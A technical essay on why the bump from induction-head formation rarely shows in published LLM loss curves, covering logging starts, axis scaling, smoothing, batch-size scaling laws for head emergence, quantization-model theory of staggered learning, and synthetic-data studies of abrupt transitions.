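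## How token budgets, logging and smoothing hide the bump in large runs

A bump large enough to break convexity can still be missing from a published loss curve. The plot may start after the bump or compress it into less than a pixel, or smoothing may flatten it.

### The missing start of GPT-NeoX-20B's curve

In the 2022 post *What do loss curves for LLMs look like?*, the AI researcher Stella Biderman, writing as BlancheMinerva, asked why the loss curve of GPT-NeoX-20B looked so unlike a well-known OpenAI plot from the scaling-law paper by Kaplan and others. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, on 400 billion tokens. Biderman read the OpenAI plot as showing a short "burn-in" followed by two transitions, one just before 100 million tokens and one just before 1 billion. The GPT-NeoX-20B curve showed no burn-in.

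A user of EleutherAI's chat server noticed that Biderman's plot started too late in training to show the bump. The run used 3.1 million tokens per step, and the first logged loss was at step 300, after about 930 million tokens. Almost everything of interest in OpenAI's plot happened before that point.

Some of the percentages in the thread don't match its token counts. Biderman puts the end of the burn-in at about 20 million tokens, or 0.05% of the run, but 20 million out of 400 billion is 0.005%, which is between six and seven steps. Biderman also gives 0.05% for the transition just before 100 million tokens, which should be at most 0.025%. The 0.25% given for the transition just before 1 billion tokens is correct. The errors don't affect the argument, since 99.75% of training came after the last of these events.

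Biderman suggested that induction heads might be connected with the rapid early improvement, but noted that the thread had not looked into this. At 3.1 million tokens per step, the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens runs from about step 800 to step 1,600, and the window for small models, 1 to 3 billion tokens, runs from about step 320 to step 970. Both begin after the first logged point, so if these timings from 2022 apply to this model, the late start of the log can't explain why the induction bump is missing. A bump at that time would have been in the logged data, but easy to miss on a plot of 400 billion tokens.

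### How wide the window is on a plot

On a linear axis, the width of a stretch of training is proportional to its share of the run. On a logarithmic axis, the doubling from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is as wide as any other doubling. The table gives the width of this doubling on a plot 1,000 pixels wide.

| Length of run | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis starting at 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
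| 10 billion tokens | 250 pixels | 151 pixels |
| 400 billion tokens | 6 pixels | 84 pixels |
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.17 pixels | 58 pixels |

The small models in the 2022 study trained on about 10 billion tokens, so the window filled a quarter of the width of a linear plot. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, which is typical of large models in 2025 and 2026, the window is a sixth of a pixel wide, and the curve would look the same whether the loss fell smoothly, bent or briefly rose. On the logarithmic axis, the window still takes up about 6% of the width, which is enough to see a bend.

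On a logarithmic token axis, a smaller drop in loss is also enough to break the curve's convexity, but this only helps if the axis starts early enough. An axis that starts at 10 billion tokens leaves out the window in which induction heads form.

The vertical scale can also hide the bump. An untrained model's loss is around 11 nats, so a plot 600 pixels high that includes the start has about 5 pixels for every 0.1 nats. Engineers often crop the top of the plot to show later progress more clearly, which can remove the early part of the curve even when the horizontal axis starts at zero.

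### Smoothing and batch noise

Most plotting tools offer to smooth the curve, usually with an exponential moving average. If yₜ is the loss logged at step t, the smoothed value is

sₜ = b sₜ₋₁ + (1 − b) yₜ

where b is a number slightly below 1. A loss from k steps ago has weight (1 − b)bᵏ, so the average mostly reflects the last 1/(1 − b) steps or so. This memory is about 100 steps for b = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for b = 0.999.

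Smoothing is set in steps, but the formation of induction heads is measured in tokens, and large runs use many more tokens per step. The small models in the 2022 study used about a million tokens per step, so the 2.5 billion tokens during which the heads formed would have taken some 2,400 steps, and smoothing over 100 steps would hardly have mattered. At 16 million tokens per step, the same period lasts only 156 steps, from about step 156 to step 312.

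Suppose the loss drops by 0.1 nats at an even rate over those 156 steps, on top of its general decline. By the end of the window, a curve smoothed with b = 0.99 shows about half of the drop. The rest appears over the next few hundred steps, so the bend is still there but later and softer. With b = 0.999, the curve shows only 7% of the drop, or 0.007 nats, by the end of the window and spreads the rest over thousands of steps. This makes the bend much harder to see, because its sharpness falls with the square of its duration.

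With b = 0.999, if the average begins at the first logged loss, that value still has 73% of the weight at step 312. The smoothed curve in the window is then mostly a slow decay from about 11 nats and shows little of what the model is learning there. Some tools correct for the starting value, but with such a long memory the corrected curve is close to a plain average of all the losses since the first step.

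A trailing window, which gives equal weight to the last w steps, has similar effects. If w is longer than the drop, smoothing spreads the drop over about w steps. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a fully documented 400-billion-token run, plots the loss at every step and its means over 100 and 2,000 steps. At 16 million tokens per step, the 100-step mean would blur the edges of a 156-step drop, while the 2,000-step mean would make it about 13 times less steep.

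Engineers can also set the smoothing in tokens, which makes its effect easier to judge. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026), a study of fast approximations to functions such as the sigmoid, smooths its training curves with a half-life of one billion tokens. The weight of each logged loss halves with every billion tokens that follow. A curve smoothed this way would show about half of an evenly spread drop by the end of the 2.5-billion-token window, much like b = 0.99 in the example above.

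Smoothing is meant to remove the noise caused by batches varying in difficulty, but large batches have little of this noise. The largest of the six open models in the report *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, has 375 billion parameters and used 33.6 million tokens per step. In one example, its loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 nats, which the report describes as about 15 times the usual fluctuation, so the usual fluctuation was about 0.012 nats.

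The fluctuation of 0.012 nats is more than twenty times what we would expect if all 33.6 million predictions were independent and varied by about 3 nats each (an invented figure). Predictions within a text are not independent, because some texts are harder than others throughout. The batch held 4,096 sequences, so a variation of about 0.75 nats in average loss between sequences would produce a fluctuation of this size.

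A drop of 0.1 nats is about eight times as large as this noise. The noise was measured well into the run, and the loss may fluctuate more at the start, but the measurement suggests that a drop of this size would be visible in a large run with almost no smoothing. In a run with a million tokens per step, the noise would be nearly six times as large, or about 0.07 nats, if it followed the usual square-root rule. That run would need some smoothing, but its window also lasts thousands of steps, which is long enough to average over many steps.

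### When the heads should form in a large run

So far the calculations have borrowed their dates from the 2022 study, whose models used much smaller batches than most large runs do now. Aoyama and colleagues looked for a formula that would predict the date from the training settings. For each model they plotted the best prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three connected straight lines to it: a flat start, a rise and a plateau. They took the point where the rise begins as the point of emergence. The number of tokens processed by then follows

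N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the context length in tokens. The number of steps is N/(BC), which is proportional to B^−0.37 × C^−0.62. Doubling the batch size thus cuts the steps needed by about 23%, but raises the tokens needed by about 55%. A larger batch gives a better estimate of which way to move the weights, though not twice as good.

The team fitted the formula to 35 models, 29 of their own with 50 to 350 million parameters and six Pythia models with up to 7 billion. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts is 0.986. When they fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the other seven, it explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of steps. Model size made no detectable difference (p = 0.97).

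The paper describes the law's range as more than three orders of magnitude in model size and five in tokens per step, but its own figures give smaller ranges. Model size runs from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, a factor of 140, and tokens per step run from 500 to 2 million, a factor of 4,000. The top of the token range comes from a single batch size, 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which all six Pythia models used. The largest batches among the team's own models had about half a million tokens.

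A large run might use B = 2,048 and C = 8,192, or 16.8 million tokens per step. The formula then gives about 2.1 billion tokens, or about 130 steps. A second fit, which uses only six of the settings and averages over three random seeds, gives 1.8 billion. Both results are extrapolations, because this run has eight times as many tokens per step as any model in the first fit and 32 times as many as any in the second.

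These estimates may be too low. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the heads began to form after about 970 steps at batch size 128 and about 810 steps at batch size 512, a decrease of 16% rather than the 40% the formula predicts. Aoyama and colleagues expect the number of steps to level off once a bigger batch no longer improves the weight updates much. If it levelled off at 800 steps, a run with 16.8 million tokens per step would need about 13 billion tokens, so the heads could form well after the 2022 window.

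Kaplan and others also used the setting with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens for their scaling-law models. At this setting, induction heads began to form after about 0.43 billion tokens. The second transition that Biderman saw in OpenAI's plot comes somewhat later, just before 1 billion. Induction heads could therefore have caused it, but the match is too loose to establish this without measuring the heads.

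### Testing the law on the 2022 models

The small models in the 2022 study used about a million tokens per step and a context of 8,192, so B was about 128. For these settings, the formula predicts about 0.37 billion tokens, or 360 steps. Olsson and colleagues' lower range for the phase change starts at about 1 billion tokens, nearly three times as many.

Different definitions could explain part of the gap. The formula gives the point when prefix matching first rises, while Olsson and colleagues use the rapid change in the in-context learning score, which may need fairly strong heads. But their prefix-matching scores also rose sharply during the phase change, so the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain a factor of three.

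Context length is a better candidate, since 8,192 tokens is four times the longest context in the fit. Up to 2,048 tokens, the heads formed in fewer steps when contexts were longer, partly because each step covers more text. But a longer context also makes the right earlier token harder to find, and Aoyama and colleagues suggest that this could eventually outweigh the benefits and delay the heads, though they haven't confirmed it. If contexts beyond 1,024 tokens brought no further benefit, the heads in the 2022 models would need the 970 steps measured at batch size 128, which is almost exactly 1 billion tokens.

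Another candidate is the learning-rate warm-up. In the team's own models it lasted 1% of training, or 10 million tokens. In the small 2022 models it lasted until 1.5 billion tokens, so most of the early steps were much smaller than normal. As a rough correction, suppose the heads form once the sum of the learning rates over all steps reaches a fixed total. If the learning rate rises linearly over W steps, a change that would take U steps at the full rate takes √(2WU) steps. With W = 1,430 and U = 360, this is about 1,010 steps, or 1.06 billion tokens.

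Either explanation alone is therefore enough to account for the gap, and the available data can't distinguish between them. The Pythia runs are somewhat at odds with the warm-up explanation, because their warm-up also lasted about 1,430 steps and the overall fit is good with them included. The learning rate itself may also contribute, because the team trained all of its own models with the same peak value and left it out of the formula. The training text seems less likely to affect the timing, since less repetition in the data slowed the rise in prefix matching but didn't detectably change when it began.

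The law is useful for small and medium batches, and it shows convincingly that the token count at which induction heads form in one training setup doesn't carry over to another. For a large run it gives only a rough estimate. Induction heads probably start to form between 2 and 20 billion tokens, often before warm-up ends.

### Published curves from 2025 and 2026

Recent technical reports mostly use loss curves to show that training was stable, and the beginning of the curve is of little use for that. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, plots the loss at every step without smoothing, which is ideal for finding a bump, but leaves out "the very beginning of training for clarity". The plot's linear horizontal axis covers 15.5 trillion tokens, and its loss scale runs from 1.3 to 2.0. A model that has seen only a few billion tokens would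 normally have a loss above 2.0, so the limited loss scale alone probably excludes the phase change.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also plots every step without smoothing and omits the initial steps. The run began with about 16.8 million tokens per step, and its warm-up took 2,000 steps. The report doesn't give the number of omitted steps, but leaving out 300 would remove the whole 2022 window.

*K2-Horizon* compares four models with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters and counts progress from the end of a 3,000-step warm-up. Each step covers 19.9 million tokens, so the curves start after about 60 billion tokens. They plot every hundredth step, or one point per 2 billion tokens. Even if the curves started at the first step, only one or two points would fall in the window where induction heads form.

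Other reports show the loss curve for the whole run. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), from Huawei, covers all 13.2 trillion tokens of a 135-billion-parameter model's pre-training. *K2-V2* (2025) covers 1.25 million steps of training for a 70-billion-parameter predecessor of the K2-Horizon models, leaving out the stretches that the engineers discarded by restarting from an earlier checkpoint. The captions don't mention smoothing or a starting point. On a linear plot 1,000 pixels wide, the 2022 window would take up about 0.2 pixels for either model. Each pixel of the K2-V2 plot would cover 1,250 steps, and the formula predicts that the heads begin to form at about step 160.

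The next table compares the formula's predictions with the length of the warm-up. The true dates may well be later, for the reasons above.

| Run | Tokens per step at the start | Predicted start of induction heads | End of warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra* | 4.2 million | 1.1 billion tokens | 17 billion tokens |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | 16.8 million | 2.6 billion tokens | 34 billion tokens |
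| *K2-Horizon*, 3.7B to 36B | 19.9 million | 2.4 billion tokens | 60 billion tokens |
| *K2-Horizon*, 375B | 33.6 million | 3.3 billion tokens | 151 billion tokens |

In all of these runs, the predicted point falls in the first tenth of the warm-up. The rough warm-up correction would move it to about 6 billion tokens for Pangu Ultra and 17 billion for the four smaller K2-Horizon models, still inside the warm-up. Either way, a plot that starts when the warm-up ends would not show the phase change.

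The bump is more likely to be visible in shorter runs. The curves in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* cover 100 billion tokens, so the window would be 25 pixels wide on a linear plot of 1,000 pixels. The paper also plots a subsample of the unsmoothed losses. *OPEN-1B* plots the loss at every step of the full run, on a logarithmic scale. A bend could in principle be visible in that line, but is unlikely to show in the bold line, which averages over 2,000 steps, or almost 10 billion tokens at the run's average batch size.

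*OPEN-1B* fits a power law to its training loss, excluding the first 5 billion tokens because the learning rate and batch size were still rising. This is sensible for describing the long-term trend, but it leaves out both windows from the 2022 paper, so the fit provides no smooth baseline for spotting a bump there.

A bend near the start of a loss curve may have a cause other than the formation of induction heads. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two loss spikes at the very beginning of a run, which the engineers traced to data with abnormally little variety, such as a single token repeated through an entire context.

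### Not visible or not there

The published curves of the largest runs are therefore not evidence for or against the bump, because three different histories would produce the same plots. The heads might have formed quickly and caused a bump in the average loss. They might have formed too slowly to cause one, perhaps because the learning rate was still low. Or they might have formed quickly while the rest of the loss was falling so steeply that the extra drop didn't show.

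The last case is plausible at large batch sizes. If the heads form after 130 steps, the model is still learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow it, and the loss may be falling by several hundredths of a nat per step. An extra drop of 0.1 nats spread over 100 steps would add only 0.001 nats per step. Nobody seems to have published a curve that would show which of the three happened in a run of this size.

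Plotting the loss at every step from the first, on a logarithmic axis and with smoothing over no more than about 20 steps, would show whether there is a bend. Most teams probably have this record already, since the average loss is only one number per step. The K2-Horizon release includes the training logs of all six models, so it should be possible to draw the missing part of the curve.

Linking a bend to induction heads also requires checkpoints from the same period, and these are much rarer. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only available model family with early enough checkpoints. The original OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so the first comes after about 4 billion tokens. The OLMo model that Xu followed has one at 2 billion tokens, but that is still only one point near the beginning.

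Recent open releases include many checkpoints, but these are spread over the whole run. The K2-Horizon team saved one about every 250 steps to recover from failures, then deleted most of them, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. For the four models trained on 22 trillion tokens, 250 steps are 5 billion tokens and 5,000 steps are about 100 billion. The public release has at most 70 checkpoints per model, including those from later training stages, so the average gap in pre-training is more than 300 billion tokens.

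Spacing checkpoints by ratio instead of by a fixed number of steps would solve most of this. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints over 1 billion tokens, starting at 250,000 tokens and widening the gaps as training went on. The weights of the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model take up 70 gigabytes, so twenty extra copies from the first 20 billion tokens would need 1.4 terabytes, compared with 21.6 terabytes for the training data released with the models.

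## Why later transitions rarely show in the average loss

Better logs and plots would make the induction bump easier to find, but they would probably reveal few later transitions. A language model keeps learning new things for the rest of training. If it learns them at different times, each one lowers an average loss that is already falling for many other reasons, and many abrupt drops can add up to a smooth curve.

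### Steps that add up to a power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of scaling laws on this idea. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and at any time the network has either learned it or not. The network learns the most frequently useful quanta first. The share of predictions that quantum k helps with follows a power law:

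p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions it helps with, a network that has learned the first n quanta has a loss above its floor proportional to n^−α. Rare quanta also take longer to learn. If the time needed is proportional to 1/p_k, the loss above the floor after T steps is proportional to T^(−α/(α+1)). This is a smooth power law, even though each quantum arrives in a single step.

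The team tested the theory on an artificial task. The input is a string of 500 control bits and 100 other bits. Only one control bit is on, and it determines which three of the other bits matter. The network has to work out whether those three contain an odd or an even number of ones. Each control bit therefore defines a subtask, and some subtasks come up far more often than others. On each subtask, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, and the average loss followed a smooth power law.

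Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied the same kind of task with a model simple enough to solve exactly. In this model, skill k has a strength R_k, which is the product of two trainable numbers and grows from near 0 to 1. Under gradient descent with a squared-error loss,

dR_k/dt = 2η p_k R_k (1 − R_k)

where η is the learning rate. The solution is a sigmoid. Growth is slow at first because the update to each of the two numbers is proportional to the other, much like the parts of an induction circuit.

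When skill k arrives, the loss that remains comes from skill k and all the rarer skills. The share that skill k removes is therefore

ΔL/L ≈ p_k / (p_k + p_(k+1) + …) ≈ α/k

The time needed to learn skill k grows as k^(α+1), so the wait for the next skill is about (α+1)/k of the training time so far. Every transition has the same width on a logarithmic time axis, because a lower p_k slows the whole transition by a constant factor. Later drops in the loss are therefore smaller and closer together on that axis, but just as wide.

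The table shows the effect for α = 0.5, assuming each skill starts at a strength of 0.001. Training time then nearly doubles as a skill goes from 10% to 90%.

| Skill | Share of the remaining loss it removes | Extra training before the next skill | Skills between 10% and 90% at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 31% | 2 |
| 50 | 1% | 3% | about 23 |
| 500 | 0.1% | 0.3% | about 230 |

By the earlier convexity condition, a drop that takes one doubling must remove about 2.5% of the remaining loss to show on a logarithmic axis, and about 13% to show on a linear one. Only about the first 20 skills would show on the logarithmic axis, and only the first three on the linear axis. Even these counts are too high, because the condition assumes a single drop on a smooth background, and these drops overlap.

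Nam and colleagues also fit one constant in their model to a small real network that learned a single skill, then used the model to predict when a network trained on five skills would learn each of them. The predicted times were close, though the real network took longer to finish each skill. Its hidden neurons learned at different rates, so the curve for one skill was a sum of several sigmoids. Learning times in a transformer also followed the predicted power law.

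The solvable model assumes that skills are independent. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result without this assumption, for a two-layer network that learns to imitate another one. As the input dimension grows, the window in which the network learns each target neuron becomes negligible compared with the time before it. The total loss nevertheless stays between two power-law curves with the same exponent. The sum of many transitions can therefore look smooth even if each one is abrupt, as long as they are small and spread out.

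### How well the theory fits language

Text is messier than the artificial task. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens of the Pile for Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it dropped at several. They call these tokens polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes, and suggest that several quanta help to predict them. Because they compared finished models, their results don't directly show how the losses change during one training run.

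They also tried to find the quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how similarly each would update the smallest model's weights. One group contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They estimate the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is weak support for the theory at best.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They add that treating scaling as a smooth process might be simpler than assuming that most tokens depend on many hidden steps. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that their theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps, though it predicts the effect of model size well.

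### Learning times in a large run

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from real text. It reports over 110 training runs carried out at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. The largest model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens, while the longest run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens.

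The team followed the loss on individual tokens of a fixed validation set and fitted a sigmoid to each:

ℓᵢ(t) ≈ cᵢ + Δᵢ [1 − σ(λᵢ(t − τᵢ))]

Here cᵢ is the loss on token i after its main drop, Δᵢ is the size of the drop, λᵢ is its sharpness, and σ is the sigmoid function. The learning time τᵢ is the midpoint of the drop. Δᵢ can also be negative, for tokens that the model gets worse at predicting.

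The rate at which a fitted loss falls is a bell-shaped pulse centred on the learning time. Averaging the pulses over all tokens gives the slope of the aggregate loss. If every pulse had the same shape g, this slope would be

−dL/dt ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(t − τ) dτ

where p(τ) is the distribution of learning times. In other words, the slope of the loss curve would be a histogram of learning times, blurred by the width of a typical drop.

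To test this, Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time. The average pulse had a very similar shape across groups, and the learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. The slope they rebuilt from the pulse shape and the distribution of learning times closely matched the measured slope.

In this framework, a bump in the loss curve would appear as a peak in the histogram. The median drop was about 0.8 nats, so lowering the average loss by an extra 0.1 nats would require the main drops for about one token in eight to happen at nearly the same time.

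Most of the 110 runs are less relevant here. Fifty compared training budgets of 1 to 35 billion tokens, and 60 compared model sizes. For each comparison, the team built a scaling curve from the best results of separately tuned runs, which differs from the loss curve of one run. The large-scale evidence about a single curve comes mainly from the 300-billion-token run. In four smaller checks, with 19-million-parameter models trained on 3 billion tokens, the method explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the slope.

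On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web text first, and tokens from reasoning problems and code last. It learned common tokens before rare ones. It also learned tokens it could predict well from a few preceding words before those that needed a long context. This would fit with induction heads forming after the model has learned short phrases, but the study did not look at attention heads.

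A synthetic experiment gives the clearest evidence that the times at which a model learns different examples shape the average loss curve. Researchers trained a transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, computing the loss only on the answer. When all lengths were equally common, the average loss fell in a nearly straight line instead of following a power law. The model learned short expressions first and long ones last, and the loss on most individual examples had one clear drop. Fitting one drop per example makes more sense here than in ordinary text because each example had a single right answer.

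### The missing start of the power law

Wang and colleagues report a power law only "after the initial transient stage". They don't say how many tokens this stage lasted, but the learning rate was still warming up for the first 10% of the run, or 30 billion tokens. If the earlier estimate of 2 to 20 billion tokens for large runs is right, induction heads began to form during the warm-up and quite possibly during the transient stage.

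Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how long a transient can last. In a 5-billion-token run with a 290-million-parameter model, they waited 1,000 steps for it to subside before changing the data. Induction heads began to form after about 800 to 970 steps in some of Aoyama and colleagues' models. The two setups may differ too much for a direct comparison, but the heads could plausibly form near the end of the transient.

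So the study doesn't test whether induction heads bend the loss curve. Its smooth power law describes the part of training where, according to the staggering argument, no bumps should be visible anyway. The four small runs do cover early training, but a good overall fit to the slope is a weak test for a small bump, because the slope is steepest at the start and the fit mostly reflects how well the method follows that large initial decline.

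Wang and colleagues have released the loss trajectories of a million tokens. If the early checkpoints are close enough together, other researchers could check whether tokens that complete a repeated pair are all learned at about the same time. Such clustering would be a sign of induction heads even if the average loss curve looked smooth.

### One event per token

More basically, the sigmoid fit assigns one main drop to every token. Suppose a token's loss falls in three equal steps, after 10, 50 and 200 billion tokens of training. The fit would probably return a single broad drop in the middle. It would also assign a learning time to a token whose loss fell gradually throughout the run. The average of all the fits could still follow the aggregate loss closely, because each token's fit has four adjustable parameters.

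The similarity of the pulses is also less surprising than it sounds. If the pulses come from the fitted curves, as the formulas suggest, they are all bell-shaped by construction, and their similarity would mean only that early and late drops have similar widths. Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid as a simple way to extract the main drop from a noisy curve, and they don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

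Michaud and colleagues' polygenic tokens suggest this problem is serious. If the loss on most tokens falls at several model sizes, it may well fall at several points in training too. Separating those drops would require a finer measurement, such as splitting the change in each token's loss by direction in weight space.

There is better evidence that the learning times are more than an artefact of the fit. Wang and colleagues show tokens whose losses dropped at similar times in three runs with different random seeds, which noise alone would not produce. From step 2,000, they also gave more weight to training texts with many tokens whose learning times were between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the validation loss fell 11% faster. This shows that the fit can identify what a model is about to learn, but not whether the model learns it all at once, because the same intervention could work if the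 losses on those tokens fell gradually over that period.

### Transitions that are broad in log time

Critics of the idea that models learn through phase transitions raise a related objection, that the known transitions are abrupt only on some plots and that each takes up a substantial part of training on a logarithmic axis, perhaps more than 5%. In a run of a million steps, 5% of the logarithmic axis is one doubling, so a transition that starts at step 100,000 would last until step 200,000. Olsson and colleagues give a main range for the phase change that is also one doubling. On this view, much of what a model learns may be more accurately described as gradual, or as a huge number of tiny transitions of different sizes that average out.

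The objection makes it easier to explain why later transitions are invisible, since a broad drop bends the curve much less than a narrow one of the same height. But it weakens the stronger conclusion that a smooth loss curve hides a series of sudden jumps. The staggering argument shows that sudden jumps could produce a smooth curve, but gradual learning could produce the same one, so we can't tell from the curve which happened.

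The evidence is mixed on how broad late transitions are. In the model of Nam and colleagues, transitions take more steps the later they occur, and keep the same width on a logarithmic axis. Wang and colleagues' shared pulse implies that early and late drops take about the same number of steps, which would make late ones narrow on that axis. In their arithmetic experiment, sharpness hardly changed with learning time. The results may differ because the delays have different causes. Nam and colleagues' late skills are rare, so they get a weak training signal throughout, whereas the late examples in the arithmetic experiment were as common as the early ones but harder.

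### Parallel heads and quiet features

A model can also reorganize internally without a matching drop in the loss, for example when several attention heads develop different mechanisms at the same time.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a small two-layer transformer to label an item after seeing four labeled examples. The correct label depended on which of three tasks applied, which the model had to infer from the examples. Copying a label was not enough, because the item did not appear among the examples.

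With one head per layer, the model's accuracy rose in steps, from 30–40% to about 75% and then 100%, and the loss dropped each time. A different circuit produced each level. At first the model used only the item it had to label. Then it also used the set of labels in the context, and finally it learned which label belonged to which item.

With two heads per layer, the steps largely disappeared. One head settled on a circuit that ignored the examples, while the other moved towards a circuit that used them fully. Around training step 30,000, the second head's attention shifted markedly to a label-based pattern, but accuracy did not jump. The circuits still changed abruptly, but the model's performance no longer depended on one circuit at a time.

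Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens in large language models. This is plausible, but their evidence for hidden changes during training comes from a very small model, and mostly from accuracy rather than loss. Having many heads also doesn't guarantee a smooth curve, since the small models of the 2022 study had 12 heads per layer and their loss curves still had a bump. Parallel heads can hide a transition only if they develop at different times.

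A component can also form before it improves any prediction. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 18,544 training runs of transformers on ten tasks, such as binary addition and searching a graph. On six of the tasks, the best loss the models could reach barely improved over a wide range of computing budgets and then fell quickly. The loss curves of individual runs had similar drops.

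The team then looked for intermediate results that a standard algorithm would need, such as the carry bit in addition. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these results from the residual stream. In several tasks, the probes could recover some of the intermediate results before the loss began to fall. Naidu and colleagues call these intermediate results *quiet features*.

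To test whether the models used the features, the team removed each feature's direction from the residual stream and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random direction. Removing the carry feature lowered accuracy by an extra 41 percentage points in 16-bit addition and 75 points in 64-bit addition. Results were less consistent for the feature representing the next bit of the first number. Removing it made no difference with 16-bit numbers, but lowered accuracy by 93 points with 32-bit numbers and 6 points with 64-bit numbers.

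Accuracy can fall this far only in a model that already does well, so the test shows that the finished models need these features, but not that they still use the version that formed early on. Many of the features again became harder to read after the loss had dropped, and Naidu and colleagues suggest that the models may have switched to a different representation.

Quiet features are a separate problem from staggering because they don't show in the loss even when a model has only one task, with no others to average over. In those models, the loss eventually drops, but later than the internal change that made the drop possible. In a language model, averaging could hide that later drop too. Previous-token heads are a partial example from language. Hoogland and colleagues found that these heads form before induction heads, and their contribution to copying doesn't show in the loss until an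 induction head can use it.

### Why induction heads were the exception

The earlier estimate is that literal copying lowers the average loss by 0.05 to 0.16 nats. If the loss is 2 nats above its floor when induction heads form, copying removes 2.5% to 8% of that excess. In the example with α = 0.5, only about the first 20 skills remove at least 2.5% of the excess that remains when the model learns them. With α = 0.083, the value that Michaud and colleagues measured across Pythia model sizes, only the first three do.

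Induction heads are unlikely to be among the first three things a language model learns, since it first learns how common each token is and which short phrases are frequent. The drop in loss when they form therefore seems too large for their place in the order, at least with the measured value of α. A likely reason is that the theory treats skills as independent and has the model learn them in order of usefulness, which Michaud and colleagues list as a limitation. An induction head needs several parts that do little on their own, so it forms later than its usefulness would suggest. By then the easier gains have slowed, so a large new gain is visible in the loss curve.

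Induction heads still form early compared with most of what a model learns, when fewer other improvements are under way and the remaining loss is large. They also help predict many tokens, about 6% of the Pile by the earlier count.

Predictions of these tokens improve at roughly the same time, because one circuit can complete a surname in a novel, a variable name in a program and a phrase in a legal document. By contrast, learning one country's capital helps little with learning another's, so a model is likely to learn such facts one by one, each with a tiny drop in loss.

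A later transition could still be visible if it affected enough tokens at once. Suppose the loss is 1 nat above its floor and has the same background slope as in the earlier examples. A mechanism that reduced the loss on 5% of tokens by half a nat within one doubling of training would then lower the average by 0.025 nats, which is just enough to make the curve non-convex on a logarithmic axis.

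## How the training data sharpens, blurs or prevents the transition

How clearly the loss drops when induction heads form depends on how much of the training data the model can predict by copying from earlier in the context. In some synthetic datasets, copying helps with every prediction, and the loss drops sharply. In others, it helps with so few predictions that the heads never form. Ordinary text falls between these extremes, and the share of predictions that copying helps with varies by source.

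### Plateaus and cliffs in synthetic data

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a two-layer attention-only network with a small classifier on top. Each sequence contained eight items, each followed by its label, and then a ninth item for the network to label. There were 32 possible labels. Most sequences used new kinds of items with randomly assigned labels, so the network could find the answer only in the context.

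Guessing among all 32 labels gives a loss of ln 32, or 3.47 nats. In a long, slow phase, the network learned to pick one of the eight labels in the context at random, which corresponds to ln 8, or 2.08 nats. Then an induction head formed abruptly and the loss fell to almost zero. A simplified version of the loss has the same shape:

L = ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (M − N)e^(−z′))

Here N is the number of labels in the context and M is the total number of labels. The margin z is how far the correct label's score exceeds those of the other labels in the context, and z′ is how far it exceeds those of the labels not in the context. During the slow phase, z′ grows. The sharp drop in loss comes from z, which grows only when previous-token attention, matching and the output step all work together.

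*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with random sequences of two or three states, in which the current state determines the probabilities for the next and each sequence has its own probabilities. A two-layer transformer first treated all states as equally likely, then predicted each state according to how common it had been in the sequence so far, and finally according to how often it had followed the current state. The loss dropped quickly twice, with a long stretch of slight improvement in between. In a one-layer transformer, the second drop never occurred.

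The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether the intermediate strategy helps. Reddy removed it by using only eight labels, so that picking a label from the context was no better than picking any label. Only two of six runs then learned to use the context properly. Edelman and colleagues removed it by training on sequences in which the overall frequency of each state carried no information. Their model learned faster, even when they tested it on the original kind of sequence.

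A likely explanation is that a partial solution helps the full circuit form if the circuit can reuse it. Picking a label from the context trains the output step, which an induction head also needs. Counting states pushes the first layer to attend to the current token, at least in Edelman and colleagues' simplified model, while an induction head needs that layer to attend to the previous one. Ordinary text probably allows partial solutions of both kinds.

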